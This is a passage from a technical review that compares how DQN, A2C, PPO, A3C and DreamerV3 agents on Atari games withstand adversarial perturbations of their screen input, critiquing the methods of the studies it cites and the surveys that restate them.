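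If FGSM used the critic instead, the DQN agents faced a well-aimed attack and the PPO and A2C agents an indirect one. Any advantage for PPO or A2C at small ε could then come from the attack and not from the agents. The handicap can be serious. In two simulated robot tasks, where the study does say that FGSM used V(s), Tekgul and Marchal note that lowering the critic's estimate need not lead to a worse action, and that attacks of this kind needed ε of at least 0.2 to be effective. (This can't be compared directly with 0.01 on Atari, because the robots' inputs contain far fewer numbers for the effects to add up over.)

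The uncertainty affects the ranking of the algorithms more than the basic finding that the agents are vulnerable. PPO and A2C agents collapsed on Pong and Breakout whichever output the attack used, and their collapse would be more striking if the attack was badly aimed. It is unclear whether, under attacks of equal quality, they would have collapsed at a smaller, equal or larger ε than DQN.

### Public A2C and PPO agents on nine games

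Fujimoto and colleagues took their agents from RL Baselines3 Zoo, a public collection of trained agents, so others can attack the same networks. The nine games were Asteroids, Beam Rider, Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Qbert, Road Runner, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They evaluated each agent with ten random seeds, which varied the games but not the training, so the results again come from one training run per algorithm and game.

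Their first test measured the effect of a constant attack. An agent played 100 games, and FGSM perturbed the screen from the fiftieth game on. The same agent also played 100 games with the same seeds and no attack. The emulator and the agent behave identically given the same seeds, so the two series match up to the fiftieth game, and any later difference must come from the attack. They summed this difference over the remaining games to measure the attack's cumulative impact.

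PPO generally did as badly as A2C under constant attack, or worse. On Qbert and Space Invaders, its cumulative results were much worse at the largest values of ε. In Asteroids and Road Runner, the attack did not reduce the A2C agent's cumulative return. Fujimoto and colleagues concluded that the public A2C agents were more robust than the PPO agents.

The measure favours A2C, however. Fujimoto and colleagues note that the PPO agents in the collection have higher clean returns than the A2C agents in every Atari game, so they have more points to lose. Suppose that PPO averages 400 points per life and A2C 200, and that an attack halves both. Over 150 lives, the cumulative impact is 30,000 points for PPO and 15,000 for A2C, so the paper's protocol would rank A2C first even though both agents lose the same share of their score. If PPO's score under attack fell below A2C's, as the description of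 the results may imply, PPO would have lost the larger share as well, but the text does not give the scores needed to calculate it.

In a second test, the researchers perturbed only some of the images, chosen at random. They then extrapolated each agent's recent returns 100 episodes ahead and drew a 99 per cent prediction interval, the range in which they expected future returns to fall. PPO's forecasts were mostly higher than A2C's, but the intervals overlapped in every game except Pong, where PPO was clearly ahead.

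Fujimoto and colleagues suggest that PPO agents recover and choose better actions on the clean screens. A simpler explanation is that PPO started with higher scores and attacking only some of the screens left the order unchanged. Two algorithms can have overlapping prediction intervals and still differ reliably on average, because these intervals cover the spread of individual future returns, which is much wider than the uncertainty about an average. The Pong result is the firmest, but it compares the agents' scores during occasional attacks, not how much each agent loses because of them.

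### What ε = 0.5 means

The agents' scores in this study differed markedly from normal once ε reached 0.5. Fujimoto and colleagues do not state the pixel scale, so it is unclear how large a perturbation this is.

On a scale from 0 to 1, ε = 0.5 is half the distance from black to white. It is 50 times the perturbation that ruined nearly all the agents Tekgul and Marchal tested, and 500 times the smallest one reported in 2017. An attacker allowed this much could turn any screen uniform grey, which would make the game unplayable for anyone. A comparison at this size would measure how A2C and PPO behave when the screen is badly corrupted, rather than how sensitive they are to changes too small to see.

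If the study uses a pixel scale from 0 to 255, ε = 0.5 is half a step between adjacent levels, or about 0.002 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. That would put the study in the same range as the earlier ones.

The FGSM code came from torchattacks, a library that expects images scaled from 0 to 1 and clips its results to that range, which favours the larger perturbation. But the agents' behaviour fits the smaller one better. Tekgul and Marchal name the same public collection as the basis for their implementations, and their PPO and A2C agents failed completely on Pong and Breakout at 0.01. It would be surprising if similar agents barely reacted to changes dozens of times as large. Rounding might also explain the threshold, because the attack would start to work at exactly 0.5 if the software rounded the perturbed frames back to 8 bits. This is only a guess, but checking the experiment's code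 could settle it.

Until then, the result is hard to compare with the others. It suggests that these particular PPO agents did worse than these A2C agents under some constant disturbance. It doesn't show how large a disturbance PPO tolerates, and it has no bearing on the main claim of 2017 because no DQN agent was tested.

### A check on whether weaker agents only look tougher

Besides how losses are counted, A2C's lower clean returns are also a problem. A poorly trained agent often prefers a bad action, so pushing it towards another may leave its return unchanged or even raise it. This might explain why the A2C agents' returns did not fall in Asteroids and Road Runner.

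Dabholkar and colleagues trained A3C and PPO agents to command troops on two custom maps in StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game. In one scenario the agent attacks across a dry riverbed, and in the other it defends a base. The agents received a 256 by 256 image of the map plus 287 other numbers, and the researchers attacked them using FGSM with the loss from 2017. In most cases the median reward fell steeply even at ε = 0.05, but the A3C agent in the riverbed scenario held up even when ε exceeded 0.1.

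The A3C agent had also earned much less than the PPO agent before any attack. Dabholkar and colleagues therefore trained a new PPO agent only until its reward without an attack matched the A3C agent's, then attacked it in the same way. This PPO agent was about as resistant as the A3C agent, and the attack seldom changed either agent's action. The researchers then sampled 10,000 random points around one observation and found that both networks predicted the same action almost everywhere. The two agents' apparent robustness seems to come from having learned to respond too little to the screen.

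With this control, the gap between the algorithms largely disappears. A3C kept a marginally larger share of its clean reward than PPO at small ε and a smaller share at large ε, and Dabholkar and colleagues write that they "cannot conclusively comment" on which is more robust. Their experiment used a strategy game with a different kind of input, so it can't settle the question for Atari. The control would be easy to apply there, though. An experimenter could save PPO agents at several stages of training and attack the one whose clean return matches A2C's. *RoAd-RL* (2026) raises a similar caution, attributing a PPO agent's apparent robustness in a simple landing task to its near-random play.

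### Atari experiments from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has moved towards agents that learn a model of their environment and use it to train a policy. *WMAttack* (2026) reports results for one of these, DreamerV3, with drops in score of 0.97 on Bank Heist and Boxing, 0.88 on Breakout, 0.84 on Chopper Command and 0.52 on Assault. DreamerV3 is much newer than DQN and PPO and is trained quite differently, but it is still vulnerable to attacks on its screen input.

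These results can't be used to rank DreamerV3 against the other agents, because they come from an automated search for the most effective attack on each game, and most of the attacks it selected take several gradient steps. The listed values of ε range from 8 to 22. If the scale is 0 to 255, as numbers of that size suggest, the perturbations were between three and nine times as large as the 0.01 at which FGSM ruined the DQN, PPO and A2C agents on Breakout. A drop of 0.88 under a larger and more refined attack might mean that DreamerV3 is more robust than those agents, but differences in training and scoring could equally explain it. On Freeway the reported drop was zero, although the attack changed about half of the agent's actions. The agent may have been robust, or it may have scored nothing even without the attack.

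*ARB4WM* (2026) comes closer to a controlled comparison. It applies single-step and multi-step attacks to four agents with the same training budget and network size, and averages results over 20 evaluation runs. But the agents are all relatives of Dreamer, and the tasks involve continuous control of simulated bodies instead of Atari games.

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to apply plain FGSM to newer value-based agents alongside DQN and PPO on Atari. Testing Rainbow, which adds several improvements to DQN, would show whether the fragility reported in 2017 persists in DQN's successors. Testing PQN, a simplified method from 2024, would be even more informative. PQN learns Q-values as DQN does, but it collects experience from many games in parallel without a replay memory, as A2C and PPO do. If PQN agents failed at the same ε as DQN agents, that would suggest the weakness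 comes from the Q-values. If they withstood perturbations as large as PPO agents do, the way DQN gathers and reuses its training data would be the more likely cause.

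## Algorithm comparisons under other kinds of attack

The fast-gradient attack takes a single step, changes every pixel and acts on every frame. If DQN agents are more fragile in general, they should also lose more performance than policy-gradient agents when an attacker searches longer for a perturbation, changes only a few pixels or acts only at certain moments. Studies from 2017 to 2021 tested all three variations on DQN agents and on A3C, A2C or PPO agents. The DQN agents did worse in most comparisons, but results on Pong conflicted, and one study timed its attacks by a rule that treats DQN and policy-gradient agents differently.

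### Attacks at chosen moments

*Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Lin, Hong and colleagues, appeared in 2017, shortly after the experiment by Huang and colleagues. Lin and colleagues objected to perturbing every frame because this makes an attack easier to detect and many of the perturbations achieve nothing. In their Pong example, a perturbation at step 84 makes the agent move the paddle down instead of up and miss the ball, while one at step 25, when the ball is far from the paddle, does the agent no harm.

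To find the moments that matter, their attacker measures how strongly the agent prefers its best action to its worst. For an A3C agent this action preference is

c(s) = max π(a|s) − min π(a|s),

the probability of the most preferred action minus that of the least preferred. It is 0 if the agent finds all actions equally good and close to 1 if it is nearly certain. The attacker perturbs the screen whenever c(s) reaches a threshold β, so a lower β means more frequent attacks.

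A DQN agent has no action probabilities, so Lin and colleagues passed its Q-values through a softmax with a temperature of 1, as in the 2017 experiment, and took the same difference between the highest and lowest probabilities. For example, Q-values of 2.0, 1.9 and 1.0 give probabilities of 0.44, 0.40 and 0.16 and a preference of 0.28. An A3C agent with probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 has a preference of 0.88. With β at 0.5, the attacker would attack the A3C agent but not the DQN agent. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by trying many values of β and plotting the return against the share of steps attacked, which lets a reader compare the two agents at equal attack rates.

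The perturbations came from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses repeated optimisation to find a small change that makes a network choose a given target. Here the target was the action that the agent originally ranked lowest. The search stopped once the largest change to any pixel was below 0.007.

The five games were Pong, Seaquest, Chopper Command, Qbert and Ms. Pac-Man. On average, attacking 25 per cent of the steps did as much damage as attacking all of them. Lin and colleagues found DQN more vulnerable than A3C "in most games except Pong", and suggested that A3C's stronger play might make it more robust.

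Three of these games also appear in the 2017 experiment. Both studies seem to have found DQN weaker on Seaquest. On Chopper Command, Lin and colleagues apparently found a gap that Huang and colleagues had not singled out. The results differ on Pong, where Huang and colleagues had found DQN clearly weaker. It is unclear from the wording of the exception whether A3C was the weaker agent on Pong or the two were about level.

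The 25 per cent figure is an average, and other agents can need far fewer attacks. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran the same timed attack on their own A3C agents. Perturbing six steps on Pong (9.0 per cent of steps) and five on Breakout (4.5 per cent) was enough. They also designed an attack that predicts how far the ball will be from the paddle a moment later, and it needed only two steps in each game.

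Lin and colleagues also tried to steer agents towards a chosen screen. A video-prediction model forecast where different sequences of actions would lead, and the attacker then perturbed each frame to make the agent follow the best sequence. For targets less than 40 steps away, this succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time in three of the five games, with both DQN and A3C agents. It worked less well on Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the forecasts were less accurate. Those failures reflect the attacker's forecasts at least as much as the agents' robustness, so they help little in ranking the algorithms.

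### Possible reasons for the exception on Pong

One of the two studies used FGSM, which pushes an agent off its preferred action towards whichever alternative is easiest to reach, while Lin and colleagues pushed their agents towards the least preferred action. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) shows that these two approaches can have very different effects. In one example, a small grid world, the best and worst routes share a step, so an attacker who always pushes the agent off its best action keeps it from reaching the worst outcome.

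Pong has a milder version of this problem, because some of its actions are equivalent. An agent may lose nothing when FGSM makes it switch between them, yet fail when an attacker forces it to take its least preferred action. If FGSM caused these harmless switches more often in the A3C agents than in the DQN agents, that would explain why A3C looked better on Pong in the 2017 experiment. Checking this would require knowing how often the paddle's movement changed, which neither study reports.

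The longer search could have a similar effect. If an agent survives FGSM only because the first gradient is a poor guide, repeated steps can still defeat it. The usual form of the Carlini–Wagner attack also compares the network's raw outputs, so it doesn't depend on a softmax temperature the attacker must choose for DQN. Both differences make it a fairer test than FGSM.

The perturbations may also have been too large to show the difference that Huang and colleagues saw. Huang and colleagues reported severe losses at ε as low as 0.001, a seventh of Lin and colleagues' limit of 0.007. In a later experiment by Tekgul and Marchal, DQN, PPO and A2C agents all collapsed on Pong at 0.01. At 0.007, an attacker can probably change either agent's action almost at will. The comparison would then measure how many badly timed mistakes an agent can survive rather than how small a perturbation can cause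 one.

The agents also differed. Huang and colleagues used the same small network architecture for all their algorithms. Lin and colleagues followed the original papers, so their DQN agents had three convolutional layers and their A3C agents, if they used the standard feed-forward version, had two. Their paper doesn't mention training several agents per algorithm or selecting the best ones.

Most of these differences apply to all five games, so they can't easily explain why Pong was the only exception. The timing of the attack is a more likely explanation, because a point in Pong depends on a few moments when the ball reaches the paddle. The exception could also be due to chance. If Lin and colleagues tested one agent per algorithm and game, a single unusually fragile A3C agent would be enough to produce it.

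### Changes to a few pixels

Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Minimalistic Attacks*, studied how little an attacker needs to change. Their attacker can feed screens to the agent and see its outputs, but can't read the network's weights or compute gradients. They tested DQN, A2C, PPO2 (a software implementation of PPO) and ACKTR, a policy-gradient method that resembles A2C but limits the size of each update, as TRPO does. The agents came from a public collection, had trained for 40 million steps and shared one network design. The six games were Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders, Seaquest, Qbert and Beam Rider.

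The attacker searches with a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of guesses by keeping, combining and randomly altering the best ones. Each guess gives the positions and new brightness values of between one and ten pixels. The algorithm starts with ten random guesses and scores each by

D = (highest probability of any other action) − (probability of the original action).

If D is positive, an agent that always takes its most probable action has switched to a different one, and the search stops. Otherwise the algorithm keeps the best fifth of the guesses, builds new ones from them and tries again, up to 400 evaluations. For DQN, Qu and colleagues again turned the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax. This conversion matters less here than in FGSM because it never changes which action ranks first, so D turns positive at the same perturbation whatever the temperature.

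The attacker changes only a few pixels but may turn a pixel from black to white. On Breakout, changing a single pixel, about 0.014 per cent of an 84 by 84 frame, cut the return by more than half for all four algorithms. In most of the games, changing four or fewer pixels defeated the agents almost completely.

The results for individual games do not consistently favour one family. On Qbert, changing two pixels cut the DQN agent's return from 10,000 to 0, but Qu and colleagues give no matching numbers for the other three agents. On Space Invaders, the A2C agent started with a higher return than DQN but lost it faster as more pixels were changed. DQN had looked clearly worse on this game under the fast-gradient attack in 2017, so that ranking did not carry over to this attack, at least for these two agents.

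### Why an entropy threshold spares DQN agents

Qu and colleagues also limited which frames the attacker could change. They measured the agent's uncertainty by the entropy of its action probabilities, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

ζ(s) = −Σ p(a) · log p(a) / log m,

where m is the number of actions. A low value means that the agent strongly prefers one action, and the attacker acts only when ζ falls below a threshold. The purpose is the same as that of the action preference, but Qu and colleagues plotted the returns against the threshold itself, and the same threshold can select very different numbers of frames for different agents.

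In the earlier illustration, the policy-gradient agent's action probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 have an entropy of 0.34. The DQN agent's Q-values of 2.0, 1.9 and 1.0, after a softmax with a temperature of 1, have an entropy of 0.93. With the threshold at 0.5, the attacker attacks the policy-gradient agent but not the DQN agent, although both prefer the same action. The softmax temperature doesn't affect which action the DQN agent chooses, but lowering it to 0.05 would reduce that agent's entropy to 0.33, and the attacker would then attack both agents.

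In the experiment, the DQN agents' returns on Pong and Seaquest stayed stable as the threshold rose until it was close to 1, while the PPO2 agents were more sensitive. Qu and colleagues infer that the attacker struck far fewer DQN frames at a given threshold because it had to derive the probabilities from Q-values. DQN's apparent robustness in these two games may therefore be mostly due to fewer attacks. Plotting the return against the share of frames attacked, as Lin and colleagues did, would have shown whether DQN was still more robust when the same share of frames was attacked.

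This bias makes the result on Breakout more striking. The DQN agent's return fell from 224 to 13.7, a relative loss of 0.94, when the attacker changed one pixel in an average of six frames out of about 535, or about 1 per cent. An agent has five lives in Breakout and loses one whenever it misses the ball, so six frames is little more than one per life. Under the same settings, the attacker attacked the PPO2 agent in 27 frames and also caused a large drop in return.

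The rule may have picked better moments to attack DQN than PPO, so the result doesn't establish that DQN was over four times as fragile. A DQN agent's entropy falls when its actions lead to very different future scores, which is when a wrong move does most harm. A PPO agent can also become nearly certain of an action when the choice hardly matters, and perturbing those frames would achieve little. A fair test would attack both agents in the same number of frames, or at moments chosen by a rule that doesn't use the agents' own outputs.

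The comparisons by number of pixels, including those on Qbert and Space Invaders, are less exposed to this bias. In these comparisons, Qu and colleagues set the threshold at the mean entropy of all frames. If they calculated that mean separately for each agent, DQN's higher entropy would also have raised its threshold. But a mean need not split the frames in half, so the attacker might still have attacked somewhat more than half of one agent's frames and fewer of another's.

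### Perturbations computed on other models

An attacker can avoid the softmax by computing perturbations on a separate model. *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Inkawhich, Chen and Li, applies this to DQN and PPO agents on Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest. The attacker can intercept and alter the screens, and may be able to see the agent's actions and rewards, but can't play the game.

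They trained three kinds of substitute model on what such an attacker could observe:

- an imitator, which predicts the agent's next action from the screen;
- an assessor, which predicts the future reward from the screen;
- a next-frame predictor, which needs neither actions nor rewards.

For comparison, they also computed perturbations on a second agent trained the same way as the target. They tested one-step and repeated-step attacks at five values of ε and averaged the returns over ten episodes.

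The imitators did about as much damage as the second agent in all four games. The assessors generally needed a larger ε, and the next-frame predictors were generally less effective still, except in Breakout, where they roughly matched the imitator and the second agent. Inkawhich and colleagues attribute this exception to Breakout's predictability, since its next frame follows exactly from the current one, while Pong, for example, has an opponent that the agent doesn't control. Repeated steps worked little better than a single step, perhaps because they fit the perturbation too closely to the model used to compute it.

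These results show that both DQN and PPO agents are vulnerable to models trained for quite different tasks. They don't establish which is more vulnerable, because the paper shows the losses in each game only as curves and doesn't compare the two algorithms in its text.

A ranking from this experiment would not describe ordinary agents, because its agents were trained with random noise. Inkawhich and colleagues first found that small uniform random noise significantly reduced agents' returns, which conflicts with the results of Kos and Song and of Tekgul and Marchal, who found small noise largely harmless. To make sure that any later damage came from the computed perturbations and not just from noise, Inkawhich and colleagues added random noise during training and used only the resulting agents in the rest of the study. Such training can also make an agent more resistant to gradient attacks,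 and it may not help DQN and PPO equally.

The method could still support a fairer comparison. The next-frame predictor has no Q-values or action probabilities, so its perturbations don't favour either family by design. Inkawhich and colleagues also built a timing rule that works the same way for both. For each possible action, one model predicts the next frame and the assessor estimates its value, and the attacker strikes when these values differ widely. Against both DQN and PPO agents, this worked markedly better than attacking at random moments, but less well than timing the attack with the second agent. Using the rule on ordinary agents at equal attack rates would avoid the bias of the entropy threshold.

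*Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information* (2019) extends black-box attacks, which don't use the agent's weights, to DQN, A2C and Rainbow agents on Pong and Space Invaders. It suggests that the attacker's knowledge of how an agent recovers from its mistakes limits the success of such an attack over many decisions. Two agents that are equally easy to push into a wrong move may therefore get different returns.

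### DQN and A2C under very small perturbations

*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) has the most useful numbers for this question. It reports the returns of undefended DQN and A2C agents under several white-box attacks, averaged over 1,000 episodes. One attack uses the objective from 2017, which lowers the probability of the agent's preferred action. The paper's own attack, PA-AD, also takes later steps into account. It trains a second program by trial and error to choose which way to push the target's policy at each step, then computes the pixel change that pushes the policy furthest in that direction.

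Both algorithms have results for five games, including the maze games Alien and Tutankham and the chase game Road Runner. The table gives relative losses calculated from the published returns, with the lowest score taken as −21 in Pong and 0 in the other games.

| Game | Agent | ε | Clean return | Relative loss, 2017 objective | Relative loss, PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | DQN | 0.0002 | 21 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
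| Pong | A2C | 0.0005 | 20 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Alien | DQN | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Alien | A2C | 0.001 | 1,615 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Tutankham | DQN | 0.00075 | 227 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Tutankham | A2C | 0.001 | 258 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Road Runner | DQN | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Road Runner | A2C | 0.002 | 34,367 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Seaquest | DQN | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Seaquest | A2C | 0.005 | 1,752 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

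DQN faced a smaller ε than the other agent in every game, so their losses are not directly comparable. But a larger ε allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so where DQN lost more, it would presumably also have lost more at an equal ε. DQN lost more on Pong, Alien and Tutankham under both attacks, and on Road Runner under PA-AD. Alien is the clearest example because the two agents had almost the same clean return.

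The A2C agent showed the opposite pattern, losing the larger share of its score, on Seaquest and on Road Runner under the 2017 objective. These results are inconclusive because its perturbations were ten times as large on Seaquest and four times as large on Road Runner.

On Seaquest, random noise at ε = 0.0005 reduced the DQN agent's return from 10,650 to 8,177, a relative loss of 0.23, while noise ten times as large left the A2C agent's return at 1,752. No other Atari agent in the study lost nearly as large a share of its return to such faint noise, so this DQN agent seems unusually fragile. The result also shows that small random noise can do harm, although several studies report that it is harmless.

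These gaps occur below ε = 0.004, a range that the results of Tekgul and Marchal had left open. The gaps between DQN and A2C on Pong, Alien and Tutankham all occur at perturbations of 0.001 or smaller. On Pong, the DQN agent lost every point to PA-AD at ε = 0.0002, about a twentieth of the step between adjacent 8-bit pixel values.

This is the best support for the 2017 ranking from a later study, though it concerns A2C instead of A3C or TRPO. It doesn't extend the ranking to PPO, which Sun, Zheng and colleagues tested only on simulated robots. They don't describe repeating the comparison with agents from other training runs, or specify in the main text whether the A2C agents sampled their actions. If the agents did, some of their resistance could come from sampling, and the version of PA-AD used against them would have been different from the one used against DQN.

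In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a newer attack that plans ahead, using a transformer trained to choose each perturbation based on the previous ones. They report an improvement of about 3 per cent over an existing attack that learns from rewards. This improvement is small compared with the gaps between DQN and A2C on Pong, Alien and Tutankham.

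### How surveys restated the ranking

Surveys have presented the early evidence as more consistent than it was. Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *The Faults in Our π\*s*, write that Huang and colleagues demonstrated that DQN is more susceptible. They describe Lin and colleagues' results as "in accord with" this finding and as showing that DQN agents are more vulnerable than A3C agents, but they leave out the exception on Pong.

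Lin and colleagues tested two of the three games where the first experiment had found the clearest gap, and their results agreed with it on only one. A reader of the survey would instead conclude that both experiments found the same ranking. The survey's omission of Pong matters more than omitting a game that only one study had covered, because Pong is where the second experiment could most directly have confirmed the first.

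*Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) includes both experiments in a summary table of algorithms, games and types of attack. The table accurately describes what each study tested, but it doesn't show that the results for Pong differ.

The 25 per cent figure has also been cited for applications in which it was not measured. Sun, Zhang and colleagues, who studied Pong, Breakout and a driving simulator, write that Lin and colleagues needed to attack 25 per cent of the steps in the same applications. But Lin and colleagues tested neither Breakout nor the simulator, and their figure was an average over five games.

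## Which games proved most and least fragile

Papers that propose a defence usually attack an undefended agent first, to show how much the defence helps. These baseline results are useful for comparing games because they cover the same few Atari games at nearly the same perturbation size. A weak baseline makes a defence look more effective, which could bias the results, but the papers used standard attacks, and separately trained agents failed in much the same way.

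### Baselines from defence papers

*Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Fischer, Stalder and colleagues, 2019) tested DQN on five games: Pong, Freeway, Bank Heist (the player drives a getaway car through a maze, robbing banks and avoiding the police), Road Runner (a bird eats seeds along a road while a coyote chases it) and Boxing (each punch that lands scores a point). *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) used the same games except Boxing. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) kept those four for comparison and added an A3C agent. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers chose these games because they are easy for Q-learning agents, so the four may not represent Atari games in general.

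The usual attack in these papers is projected gradient descent (PGD), which divides the fast-gradient step into K smaller ones:

x_(k+1) = x_k + (ε/K) · sign(∇J(x_k)).

The attacker recomputes the gradient after each step, and K steps of size ε/K move a pixel by at most ε. The loss J is the same as in the 2017 experiment, so PGD with K = 1 is the fast-gradient attack. Fischer and colleagues used K = 1, 4 and 50. Zhang and colleagues used K = 10, as did Oikarinen and colleagues.

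The table gives the clean return, then the return under PGD. The DQN columns use ε = 1/255 or 0.004, which are nearly equal. The A3C column gives three returns under attack, at ε = 1/255, 3/255 and 5/255. Where the second column has several entries, each is a different paper's measurement of the same agent.

| Game | DQN released by Zhang and colleagues (K = 10) | DQN of Fischer and colleagues (K = 4) | A3C of Oikarinen and colleagues (K = 10) |
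|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 → −21 each time | 20.2 → −20.7 | 21 → 21, 21, −17.9 |
| Freeway | 34 → 0 each time | 33 → 0 | Did not learn the game |
| Bank Heist | 1,308 → 56; 1,326 → 30; 1,317 → 22 | 222 → 3.3 | 1,109 → 1,103, 535, 115 |
| Road Runner | 43,390 → 0; 41,492 → 0 | 9,407 → 0 | 34,420 → 31,040, 3,025, 350 |
| Boxing | Not tested | 95.9 → −2.8 | Not tested |

The second column contains less independent evidence than it seems to. Zhang and colleagues released their trained agents, and Oikarinen and colleagues measured them again. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024), which provides the last entry for Bank Heist and for Road Runner, apparently measured them too. The repeated measurements confirm that the attack works, but they cover only one training run per game.

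Fischer and colleagues used a separate set of agents, which saw four stacked frames, while Zhang and colleagues' agents saw only one. Both groups used improved versions of DQN, with changes such as replaying informative experiences more often.

### Games that recur as fragile

Pong, Freeway and Road Runner appear equally fragile for DQN, because attacked agents reached or came very close to the lowest possible score in all three. Even a single gradient step reduced the scores of Fischer and colleagues' agents to −21 in Pong and 0 in Freeway and Road Runner. Tekgul and Marchal's DQN agents did equally badly in Pong and Freeway, at a larger ε.

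Bank Heist looks slightly less fragile because the attacked DQN agents usually kept a few points, but the difference is too small to mean much. In the 2024 paper, the same Bank Heist agent scored 0 when it was attacked with the method of Huang and colleagues instead.

The clean scores in Bank Heist and Road Runner are also imprecise, so although scores clearly collapse under attack, the exact share lost is uncertain. Fischer and colleagues averaged scores over only 15 games, and in Bank Heist the standard deviation was 239 around a mean of 222. They say their agents usually learned to play only the first level and so tended to score about twice the mean in one game and almost nothing in the next.

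For each screen, Fischer and colleagues also searched for the largest perturbation size ε at which interval arithmetic guarantees that the DQN agent's preferred action stays the same. The average was 0.0000055 in Bank Heist and between 0.0000001 and 0.0000007 in the other four games, with Road Runner lowest. This matches Bank Heist's slight advantage in the table, but a low value doesn't prove that an agent is vulnerable, because these guarantees often greatly understate what networks without robust training can withstand.

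Freeway has the most sharply divided results, with some agents losing their entire score and others losing none. In the 2024 paper, one Freeway agent scored 21.8 without an attack and 21.7 under PGD at 1/255, although the researchers could not guarantee any of its actions. They had trained it with a squared-error version of their loss that had no term for perturbations. Agents trained with the same loss collapsed in Pong, Bank Heist and Road Runner.

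### How the scoring changes the order

A fall from a perfect score to 0 is a relative loss of 0.5 in Pong, where the score can drop to −21, but a relative loss of 1 in Freeway, where 0 is the lowest possible score.

Boxing, like Pong, allows negative scores. The score is the difference between the two boxers' points, and a match ends in a knockout at 100 punches, so scores range from −100 to 100. The next table shows the single-step results of Fischer and colleagues under three measures.

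| Game | Points lost | Share of clean score lost | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road Runner | 9,407 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Bank Heist | 205 | 92% | 0.92 |
| Boxing | 88 | 92% | 0.45 |
| Pong | 41 | 204% | 1.00 |
| Freeway | 33 | 100% | 1.00 |

Freeway agents lose the fewest points but tie for the largest relative loss. Pong agents lose by far the largest share of their clean score, but only because an agent with a score of 20 can lose 41 points. Boxing and Bank Heist agents lose equal shares, although under attack the Bank Heist agent is close to the worst possible result, while the Boxing agent, with an average score of 7.4, is still slightly ahead of its opponent.

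Random play in Boxing leads to roughly a draw, so the attack removed nearly everything the agent had learned, despite the low relative loss. In Pong, random play loses almost every point. Boxing is therefore the least fragile of the five games when measured by how close an agent comes to the worst possible score, but not by how much of its skill survives.

### How the order changes with the perturbation

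The DQN agents had already failed at 1/255, so their results don't show which games were more fragile. The A3C agent of Oikarinen and colleagues held up better, so its results do show differences between games. At 3/255, its relative loss was 0.91 in Road Runner, 0.52 in Bank Heist and 0 in Pong. At 5/255, the losses were 0.99, 0.90 and 0.93, so the loss in Pong was now higher than in Bank Heist.

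A DQN agent trained with the defence of Zhang and colleagues fails just as abruptly in Pong. In tests by Oikarinen and colleagues, it kept a perfect 21 at 3/255 but fell to −19.75 at 5/255. Its Bank Heist return at 5/255 was still 1,130, compared with 1,238 without an attack. Pong repeats much the same rally for every point, so a perturbation large enough to make the agent miss one ball may make it miss nearly all of them.

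Agents trained with a weaker version of this defence, which uses PGD to search for harmful perturbations during training, differed between games even at 1/255. Their relative losses were 0.40 in Road Runner, 0.30 in Freeway, 0.19 in Bank Heist and 0 in Pong. Road Runner had the largest loss and Pong the smallest, as with A3C at 3/255. These results don't measure how fragile undefended agents are, but they suggest that robust play is easier to learn in Pong than in Road Runner.

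The order of fragility can also change with ε outside Atari. Oikarinen and colleagues tested ordinary PPO agents on ProcGen, a set of games with automatically generated levels. At ε = 1/255, the agent lost 15 per cent of its clean score in Fruitbot, a fruit-collecting game, compared with 23 and 24 per cent in the platform games CoinRun and Jumper. At 5/255, it lost 71 per cent in Fruitbot and roughly 60 per cent in the other two.

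How fragile a game looks also depends on the levels tested. On levels it had trained on, the Jumper agent's score fell from 8.69 to 3.42 at 5/255, a loss of 61 per cent. On a wider range of levels, many of them new to it, the score fell from 4.22 to 3.15, a loss of only 25 per cent. The attacked scores are almost the same, but the agent had less skill to lose on unfamiliar levels, so the game looked less fragile. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022) describes ordinary PPO as the most robust earlier agent on Jumper, in tests that extend to 40/255.

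### What makes a game fragile

*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two sources of weakness: a network may react too strongly to small changes in its input, or the environment may punish mistakes severely. Its example is a traveller who can cross a deep valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wider one. The short bridge is better in clear weather but worse in fog. Most explanations for differences between games concern how severely the environment punishes mistakes.

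Theory offers little help in predicting these differences. Zhang and colleagues prove that an attack can reduce the expected discounted reward from any state by at most α · D, where D is the largest change in action probabilities that the attack can cause in any state, on a scale from 0 to 1, and

α = 2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R_max.

With a discount γ of 0.99 and a largest reward R_max of 1, α is 19,802. For a DQN agent, D is 1 if the attack can change the preferred action in even one state. But discounted rewards must total between −100 and 100, so no attack could lower that total by more than 200. The bound is therefore useless for undefended DQN agents. It also has no term for lives or for how often the choice of action matters, so those explanations have to be tested against the results.

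The penalty for one wrong action does not by itself determine how fragile a game is. A wrong move can lose a point in Pong and a life in Road Runner, while a collision in Freeway only knocks the chicken back. Yet DQN agents lost their entire score in Freeway.

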